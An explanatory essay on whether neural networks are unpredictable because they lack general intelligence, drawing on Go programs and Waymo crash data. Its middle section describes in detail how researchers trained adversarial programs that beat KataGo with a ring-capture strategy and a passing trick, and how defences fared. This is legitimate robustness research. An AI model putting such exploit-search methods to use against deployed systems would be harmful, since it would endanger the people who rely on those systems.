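# Are Neural Networks Unpredictable Because They Lack General Intelligence?

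## What unpredictability and general intelligence mean, and the claim that links them

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. Neural networks transcribe speech, steer cars and write text, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) runs on them. They also fail in ways that surprise the people who build and use them. The same program can beat nearly everyone at advanced mathematics but get a primary-school sum wrong, or answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another. A common explanation is that these programs lack general intelligence. On this view, they have learned only patterns from their training and have no other way to solve problems that those patterns don't cover. This explanation is hard to test because people use both "unpredictable" and "general intelligence"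 in several senses, and it is much stronger in some senses than in others.

### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enters the first layer as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, transforms the sums and passes them to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, such as the breed of the dog in the photograph.

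The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. During training, a separate program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out how much each weight contributed to that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the developer usually freezes the weights, and from then on the network is a fixed calculation. No programmer chose the weights, and nobody can tell from them how the network will handle a new photograph.

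A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. The training program supplies "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. *Deserved* should get a high probability and *grapes* a very low one. If *deserved* was the actual next word and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the usual measure of error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Changing the weights to raise the probability to 0.25 reduces the error to about 1.39. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights. In further training, people choose the better of several answers, or the model attempts problems in mathematics and programming and a grader's score is used to adjust the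 weights, a method called reinforcement learning.

The software usually produces text by drawing the next word at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the searches or code specified in the model's output and returns the results as new input.

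### Unpredictable to whom?

Unpredictability is a specified observer's inability to say in advance what a system will do, or whether it will succeed, on a given input. If a network has fixed weights and involves no randomness, anyone with a copy can predict its output perfectly by running the copy. But the same person may have no idea which of tomorrow's thousand inputs the network will get wrong. So it makes little sense to ask whether a network is unpredictable without saying who is predicting and what they are trying to predict.

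*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper from researchers mostly in Valencia and Cambridge, gives this idea a formula. In simplified form:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], with the minimum over all predictors p̂ in F_b

Here v is the outcome, such as a safe arrival; p̂ is a forecast of it; S is a penalty for bad forecasts; and F_b is the set of predictors the observer can use within a limit b on data, time and computing power. Unpredictability Q is the penalty for the best predictor in that set. If the set contains every computable function and the system involves no chance, Q is zero, as it is for the person with the copy. If the system involves chance, even a perfect forecaster incurs some penalty. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time still has an average Brier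 score of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21 per toss.

The same paper describes six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, with identical average performance of 62.5%. A forecaster can predict car A's performance well from how winding the road is, and car B's from how foggy it is. Cars C and D require both facts. For E and F, no simple function of the two gives a useful forecast, and there may be no pattern at all. Although the averages are the same, the owner of car A can choose roads it will handle well, while the owner of car F has no good way to tell which roads those are.

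Reliability is different from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes the two because failure may itself be predictable, and in the formula a system that always fails has a Q of zero. People also don't need to predict everything. A company that orders a marketing speech from a language model wants wording it could not have foreseen, but it would like to know beforehand whether the speech will offend people.

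It is often enough to run the system and check its output before using it. A programmer can test generated code, for example, but no one can check a car's left turn across traffic before the car makes it.

### Five kinds of surprise, and when each one matters

Three things decide how much a surprise costs: the damage the error does, the chance that somebody notices in time, and whether they can undo it. As a rough sum, the expected loss per use is

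p × [n × r + (1 − n) × c]

where p is the error rate, n the chance of noticing in time, r the cost of putting the error right, and c the cost of an error that nobody catches. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an email assistant errs on 2% of drafts, that the sender catches nine in ten of the errors at $5 each, and that the rest cost $200 each. The loss is about 49 cents a draft. Now suppose that an agent with access to a company's database errs on one task in a thousand, that staff catch one error in ten, again for $5, and that each of the others destroys $100,000 worth of records. The loss is about $90 a task. The agent errs twenty times less often and costs more than 180 times as much.

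Run-to-run variation means that a system gives different results when it repeats the same task. Randomly sampling words is enough to cause it. The variation does little harm when someone can compare several attempts and keep the best, and for some work it is useful. It matters when there is only one attempt and the result can't be undone, as when an agent sends a payment.

Brittleness is a large drop in performance after a change to the input that should not matter. Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, collected early cases in *Deep Learning* (2018). A program that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Sixteen networks that answered questions about a passage of text averaged 75% correct, but the average fell to 36% when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages. The cause is often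 a shortcut. Mitchell describes a network that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in the training pictures. The network would still score well on more pictures from the same source, so brittleness tends to stay hidden until people use a system outside the setting in which they tested it. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between the situations in training and those in use.

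Language models also fail in ways that do not follow human ideas of difficulty. A person who can do calculus can add, and one human skill is generally a fair guide to related ones. Language models often have a jagged profile, doing well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find similar or easier. In Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer put a standard example to Mollick, a business-school professor who helped to popularise the term "jagged frontier". Models were winning gold in mathematics olympiads, yet OpenAI had only been able to announce weeks earlier that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". Mollick replied that the frontier keeps moving.

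Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, z = (x − μ)/σ, then cap z at some limit, such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, has a J of zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, and J fell to 0.91, mainly because the visual puzzle score rose. Two tasks are far too few to judge the models overall, and Morris and colleagues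 offer the numbers only as an illustration. With a cap of 3, a model more than three standard deviations above the human average on every task would also have a J of zero, however much its scores varied above that limit.

A system with a jagged profile can still be predictable. A pocket calculator's profile is extremely jagged, but it surprises nobody because everyone knows what it is for. People are surprised when they judge a system as they would a colleague, expecting it to do the next task well because it did the last one well. This kind of unpredictability therefore matters most when people hand over work that they no longer check closely.

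Poor self-knowledge is a mismatch between how confident a system sounds and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, 90% of the answers stated with 90% confidence are correct. Mitchell points to chatbots that summarise real books accurately and produce equally assured summaries of books that do not exist. Poor self-knowledge directly lowers n, the chance of noticing an error, because readers use tone to decide what to check, and here tone does not indicate whether an answer is right.

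The last category is worst cases that an opponent finds by searching. Networks have classified stop signs that researchers lightly defaced as speed-limit signs, and turtles that researchers 3D-printed as rifles. Both examples are on Marcus's list. Average performance on ordinary photographs would never reveal such inputs. The average is also the wrong measure when someone stands to gain from a failure, because that person chooses the input and can use the same one every time.

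A system can have one of these kinds of unpredictability without another. For example, turning off random sampling removes one large source of run-to-run variation but leaves the system as brittle as before. An explanation of one kind may therefore not explain another.

### What people mean by general intelligence

The most familiar meaning of general intelligence is breadth. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The opposite is a narrow system, built for a single kind of task such as chess. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said he thinks the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) caught on largely as a reaction to such programs. Breadth comes in degrees, so this report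 uses the term general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including new ones, with little task-specific preparation. Morris and colleagues picture it as a floor under all of a model's abilities, with spikes rising above it. Other authors require more than breadth. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) lists adaptability, creativity, common sense and a memory for past problems.

François Chollet, then at Google, objected in 2019 that, with enough training data, developers can keep adding skills to a system that remains poor at acquiring new ones. He proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skills, and he built the ARC puzzles to test this. Sutskever makes a similar point by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and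 also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that current models resemble the first. In his view, even a human being is not an AGI if that means being able to do every job from the start, because people know rather little and learn as they go.

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, treat general intelligence as a threshold. They compare it to a result in the theory of computation, where a programming language either can express every computation or cannot, and surprisingly few features are enough. On this view, general intelligence is the capacity to form a new abstraction for an unfamiliar situation and plan with it at once, as a person does on hearing the rules of a new game. A system below the threshold has only a store of ready-made methods whose details it can fill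 in. Defenders of the view admit that a system with a large enough store would look the same from outside as one above the threshold. Critics add that it seems strange to say that GPT-4 has no general intelligence, and that people, who supposedly crossed the threshold long ago, take decades of schooling to become engineers, which makes general intelligence look more like a matter of degree.

Mollick's phrase "Jagged AGI" does not fit neatly into any one of these. In an April 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, yet so unreliable that people often need expertise to find out where they can trust them. He left open whether that made them AGI, but thought "Jagged AGI" was a credible description.

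The common explanation depends on the definition of general intelligence. If a system can be both general and jagged, generality does not guarantee predictability, and the explanation is doubtful even before anyone examines a case. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which responds to claims from 2026, instead takes AGI to mean robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations. By that definition, a system that breaks down on something new is not an AGI, so saying that it broke down because it lacks general intelligence only restates the failure. The explanation is informative only if people can measure general intelligence separately from the failures it is supposed to explain.

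### The claim, step by step

Its defenders rarely write the argument out in full. It needs something like these premises:

1. A neural network does well on inputs that resemble its training examples and badly on inputs that do not.
2. The world keeps supplying inputs of the unfamiliar sort.
3. A system with general intelligence would cope with many of these, because it could apply a rule or a model of the world where it has no similar example.
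4. People cannot see where the familiar ends, since two inputs that look alike to a person may lie on opposite sides of the border.

The conclusion is that neural networks fail unexpectedly because they lack general intelligence, and that more training of the same kind will change where the failures occur but won't eliminate them.

The classic evidence for the first premise is a 1997 experiment by Marcus. He trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received as input, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then handled even numbers that were not in the training examples but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), they produced 14 (1110). They failed because the last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the output unit for that digit never had to switch on during training. Adding more units and layers did not help. In an interview with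 Communications of the ACM, Marcus describes the general point as the difference between approximating a function and learning it.

Marcus built his 2018 appraisal on that result. It lists ten limits of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), including that it needs a lot of data, transfers poorly to new settings and is easily fooled. It traces many of these limits to the failure to generalise outside the "training space", which he called the main reason to look for other methods on the way to AGI. Parts of the appraisal are out of date. Marcus knew of nobody who had tried deep learning on questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and chatbots now answer such questions routinely. But in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, written in late 2025, he still calls distribution shift the core weakness of neural networks and says "reasoning" models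 have not overcome it. That December he told a conference that language models were a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

Mitchell gives the fullest recent statement of this claim. She writes that AI systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't", and that this is "arguably" due to the intrinsic limits of networks that learned to mimic human language. She argues that, unlike people, a model that predicts the next word doesn't seek out information, act on the world or care about the consequences, and that its failures suggest any model of the world it has is unlike ours. She quotes Sutskever in support: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." In the interview, Sutskever calls this the most fundamental problem and argues that it concerns learning itself. Evolution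 may have prepared people for seeing and walking, he argues, but it cannot have prepared them for mathematics or programming, and people learn those robustly too, so they probably have a better way of learning.

Marcus, Mitchell and Sutskever agree about the symptom but give different accounts of what neural networks lack. Marcus thinks it is the ability to apply abstract rules to anything, Mitchell thinks it has a lot to do with bodies and motives, and Sutskever thinks it is a principle of machine learning that somebody could discover.

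The evidence for the first premise is good for small networks and narrow systems. Sublime adds the case of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat top players but at first could not adapt to maps outside its training, something even weak human players do easily. The premise is harder to test in language models. Their training text covers so much that hardly anyone can say what counts as unfamiliar, and one can always blame a failure on unfamiliar input afterward. Sutskever similarly admits that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on data from the first and largest stage of training, or whether a given mistake reflects too little coverage in that data.

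The evidence also does not establish the conclusion on its own. Marcus's networks generalised badly but were predictable, since anyone who knows that the last digit always comes out as 0 can predict every answer. Inferring unpredictability from poor generalisation requires the fourth premise, which is about observers.

### Three rival explanations

The first rival explanation is that unpredictability comes from training and sampling. Drawing words at random makes any model's output vary from run to run, and training adds distortions of its own. Sutskever suspects that developers want good scores at release and so take inspiration from the public tests when they design reinforcement learning tasks, which produces models that excel on the tests but are mediocre on similar tasks. Mitchell reports a related effect: GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, where its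 training data ended, and much worse on later ones, so the earlier score was a poor guide to the later one. Morris and colleagues think that some forms of later training may make capability profiles more jagged, and that more or different data at the first stage may smooth them. A defender of the claim can reply that training would not so easily distort a truly general learner. Sutskever himself combines the two explanations, so his view lends support to both. To distinguish them, researchers would need to change training or sampling without changing general capability.

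Another view is that neural networks seem unpredictable because observers lack the right way to describe tasks. People sort problems by what they find hard. A forecaster who sorted car A's journeys by the colour of the other traffic would find the car erratic until they thought to measure the bends. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method or more thinking reveals a pattern. But, as with cars E and F, there may be no pattern, or it may be too complicated to be of practical help. We can only learn which car a language model resembles by trying to forecast its behaviour.

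On the remaining rival view, greater capability itself makes systems harder to predict in some ways. Part of the reason is arithmetic. An observer who knows only a system's overall success rate p, and forecasts p each time, receives an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at a success rate of 5%, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.0475 again at 95%. Success therefore becomes harder to predict as the rate rises to 50%, and easier after that. A system's actions can also become harder to predict as it improves, because more capable systems get longer tasks and more tools, and because an observer cannot foresee every move of a player who is better than she is. For example, she may be sure that a chess program will beat her without knowing how.

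### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | As general capability rises | What should reduce the surprises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing general intelligence | All five kinds shrink together | More generality; patches for single faults only shift them | Broadly capable systems that surprise people as much as narrow ones do, or narrow systems that are dependable |
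| Training and sampling | Little change from capability alone | Different sampling or training at the same level of capability | Failures that persist across training methods and with the random draw switched off |
| Missing description of tasks | Little change, unless observers also find better descriptions | A better forecaster and the same system | Forecasters with rich information who do no better than the average success rate |
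| Greater capability | Success gets harder to forecast, then easier; actions get harder to foresee | Limits on what the system may do | More capable systems whose actions people find easier to foresee |

More than one row can be true, and probably no single row explains every kind of surprise. Random draws are an obvious candidate to explain variation between runs, but they are a poor explanation for a network misreading a stop sign that an opponent has altered. The claim about general intelligence, as people usually put it, is the most ambitious of the four because it attributes every kind of surprise to one cause.

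The claim in the first row also depends on what its defender means by general intelligence. If they mean breadth, anyone can compare existing systems that differ in breadth. If they mean efficiency in learning, the comparison needs a test that developers cannot train for, which is harder to find. If they mean a threshold, the claim does not require any improvement until a system crosses it, so someone who believes that none has crossed it yet can accept every recorded failure and success without changing their mind.

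## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a simple strategy

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of whether being very good at a task makes a narrow system dependable at it. Go programs can only play Go, and they overtook the best human players soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2022, researchers trained a program that plays at about a beginner's level but beats one of the strongest Go programs almost every time.

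### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The program that lost to the beginner is KataGo, which anyone can download. Its author, David Wu, describes it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo is built around a neural network whose two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position.

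A search then refines these first impressions. KataGo explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and at each of its own turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate over the positions examined so far after move c, π(c) is the network's probability for that move, N is the number of positions examined from this point on, n(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average estimates. The second favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has hardly explored, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it explored most. Each step of the search is called a "visit", and KataGo plays better with more visits.

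KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search and its estimates of who would win towards the actual winners.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's strength by chaining together results between programs, some of which had played top professionals. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. With 512 visits of search, it rates about 4,500 on a scale where the best human then stood at 3,845, which implies that it would win about 98 games in 100 against that player. The estimate relies on a lot of extrapolation, but nobody disputes that KataGo with search is superhuman against ordinary opponents.

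### An opponent trained to beat one player

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by much the same method, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run any position through KataGo's network and read the output, which the adversary's search used to predict KataGo's replies. They did not use the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions with more and more search.

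The first weakness concerned passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary reached positions where KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the scoring rules being used. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247, although after its final move its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The average Brier penalty for these estimates was about 0.98 per game. Predicting the actual win rate of 1.2% for every game would have given a penalty of about 0.01.

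The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits. KataGo improved slowly with more search. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

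The adversary is not good at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a novice's ranking.

### The ring

A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A lot of Go therefore consists of judging which of two groups that surround each other will run out of liberties first.

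The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones, as a good player might. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a wall around the outside, leaving the ring with enemy stones on both sides and running out of liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses late, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

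Wu offered an explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong discussion from early 2023. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. The count stops at the ends of a line or a branching group, but a ring has no ends, so the count may go round again and add the same liberties two or three times. The network could then rate a ring with four liberties as safe as a group with twelve.

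Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. His best evidence was that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited the positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues also found that breaking a ring by changing one stone strongly altered a few signals at layer 26 of the network, and that retraining KataGo on rings altered the same signals. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so a wrong counting method would hardly have hurt KataGo's performance in training.

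The weakness was already partly known. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu wrote that he had seen other programs misjudge rings a couple of years before. But nobody had built an opponent that aimed for rings.

### Fourteen games out of fifteen

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a player one level below the top amateur rank, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. The project's page, *Human games*, specifies that his opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was still behind on points. He also beat the program after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a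 top human player would hardly ever lose to anyone.

The adversary did poorly against other programs without retraining. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, perhaps partly because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine, who could adapt the idea to a different opponent, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Other people used the ring against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the flaw is common among strong Go programs. These games tested only Go programs, though the *Financial Times* (2023) wrote that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness.

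### Average strength, worst case and fixed weights

A rating measures average performance against the opponents who happen to turn up. Worst-case performance is the win rate against the most damaging opponent that an attacker could find within some budget. Suppose that KataGo wins a fraction a of games without a dangerous ring and b of games with one, and that a fraction q of games contain one. Its average win rate is

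(1 − q) × a + q × b

If a is 98%, b is zero and q is one in a thousand, KataGo's average win rate is 97.9%, which is only a tenth of a point below a and too little to notice. But an opponent who can produce a ring every time raises q to 1, and KataGo's win rate falls to b, or zero. A driverless car's crash rate is also an average, but other drivers rarely try to cause a crash.

KataGo trained by playing against itself. Its opponent presumably misjudged rings in the same way, so it was unlikely to play for them. This would explain why self-play did not find the ring, even though each side was trained to beat the other and idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

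The other problem is that KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it could improve only when its developers retrained it. Search adjusts its choice of move during a game, but nothing from a lost game carries over into the next, so Pelrine could keep using the same strategy. A human opponent would probably have become suspicious of rings after a loss or two.

### Three attempts at a defence

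Wu began that retraining in December 2022. He had KataGo start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and later a few tenths of a percent. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the retrained network of May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined whether this defence and two others could withstand new adversaries. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, including two from the earlier work.

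| Program under attack | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training, as % of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – | 6% |
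| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the last round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| New program without convolutions | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" was a new kind of mistake in which KataGo let the adversary capture two stones when the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from capturing back. KataGo did this even though its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

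For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo generally learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, and it kept beating the older ones. But the final network lost to new variations on the ring, which people find only subtly different and about equally easy to defend against. A commenter in *Go has been un-solved* had predicted a different failure, in which the network would learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this while learning about another corner, and repeat this forever.

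The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The program reached roughly top human level and won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time. So the flaw does not require convolutions, although they may still contribute to it in KataGo. This attack was the weakest in one respect, because the adversary had far more training than the program it beat.

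The defences did make attacks harder, especially against deep search. Tseng and colleagues also used 18 times as much computing power on attack as on defence in the nine rounds, so a way to generate attacks with less computing power might allow many more rounds and a better result. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and later ones may do better.

### What was KataGo missing?

The argument that these programs lack general reasoning starts from how easily people handle the attack. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and reliably, on purpose, do substantially better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could save the game virtually every time. Someone who understands why rings are dangerous can apply that understanding to a ring of any size, whereas KataGo was trained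 on many examples and still lost to new shapes. Marcus's distinction between approximating a function and learning it fits this difference rather well.

But judging such positions does not seem to require generality. In the passing games, the adversary's own network predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it actually won 98.8%. That network was much smaller than KataGo's and no more general, but it had trained on the right positions. Ordinary software can also easily count a ring's liberties correctly, and the part of KataGo that enforces the rules has to do so to determine when to remove the stones.

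Perhaps KataGo just failed to learn one rule of counting. Wu's edited positions are good evidence for this, and the ring is the only known attack that still works well against deep search. But the passing trick and the gift don't involve rings, so a perfect counting rule would not have prevented every loss. This explanation also leaves open why KataGo didn't learn the rule from so much practice with rings.

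A less striking explanation for KataGo's losses is that anyone can find a weakness in a player who never changes. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so no player is perfect, and the adversary had about a million training games in which to look for a mistake. Participants in *Go has been un-solved* compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess match against Magnus Carlsen. I think the best reply came from one of them, who said that a weakness in Carlsen's play would probably take another elite grandmaster to exploit, whereas a program that loses to novices can exploit KataGo's. This can't be checked, because Carlsen can't be held fixed as KataGo was. Fixed weights explain why KataGo kept losing in the same way, but not why the mistake was so elementary. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while it is in use, which would separate the two questions,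 but they did not test any.

If general intelligence means the ability to learn a rule from examples and apply it to new cases, the Go results support the claim that neural networks are unpredictable because they lack it. The results provide little evidence about whether breadth would help, since every program tested was narrow.

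## Driverless cars: measured crash rates and failures in rare situations

Driving, like Go, is a single kind of task, but nobody can list everything that can happen on a street. A driver may meet an escaped horse, a parade or a fallen power line. People who think neural networks lack general intelligence have therefore often used driverless cars as an example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven enough miles to test the idea. Its cars are in far fewer crashes than human drivers, but they still make mistakes that most human drivers would avoid.

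### The argument from rare situations

Marcus has made this argument for years. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, he defines edge cases as "out-of-the-ordinary circumstances that often confound machine learning algorithms" and adds that complicated domains tend to have more of them. A car's training data may contain thousands of ordinary left turns but none past a fallen power line. More driving adds examples, but there are always stranger situations that the data doesn't cover. A person who has never seen a fallen line can still work out why to keep away from it. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, Marcus also argues that if more than $100 billion and all that data had not produced true self-driving, hopes of AGI arriving soon were wildly unrealistic.

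Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, agrees that a system with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive, but he says that a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence at that level. Yet in an earlier essay on edge cases, he expected it to be a very long time before cars drove around the streets with no human in them.

The disagreement turns on whether a safe driver has to handle every situation or only enough of them. Suppose that situation i comes up λᵢ times per million miles and that the car crashes in a fraction fᵢ of those cases. Its crash rate is then

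R = Σ λᵢ × fᵢ

R can be small even if the list of possible situations is endless, as long as the strange ones are rare enough in total or the car usually does something harmless, such as stopping, when it meets one. So we can't tell whether the cars are safe from the fact that the list is endless, and someone has to measure R to find out.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record online, and by the end of June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's own crashes are easy to count because US regulators require the company to report them. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* explains that finding the right human baseline is harder, since people don't report every crash.

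Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, they also correct for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two cars is one crash involving two vehicles, and a robotaxi company records only its own car. Comparing the company's figure with a count of crashes would make the robotaxis' crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

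On this comparison, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The table breaks down injury crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
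|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–>99% |
| Between vehicles, sideways contact | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

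The intervals treat Waymo's counts as Poisson variables, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the human baseline as exact, although it isn't. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. That is still a big reduction, and no plausible error of this sort would eliminate it.

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction, and they make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. So human drivers probably cause many of these crashes.

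Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, read the written accounts of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met this standard over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower. For police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injury crashes. Waymo also gives extra weight to busy districts, which probably raises the human crash rate it uses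 for comparison there. The size of its advantage in San Francisco is therefore less certain than the overall result.

The human baseline in these comparisons includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a lower crash rate doesn't mean Waymo's cars are safer than a sober driver who is paying attention. Waymo would like to make that comparison but has no good estimate of how many miles such people drive. Its figures also leave out freeways, where its cars have driven much less.

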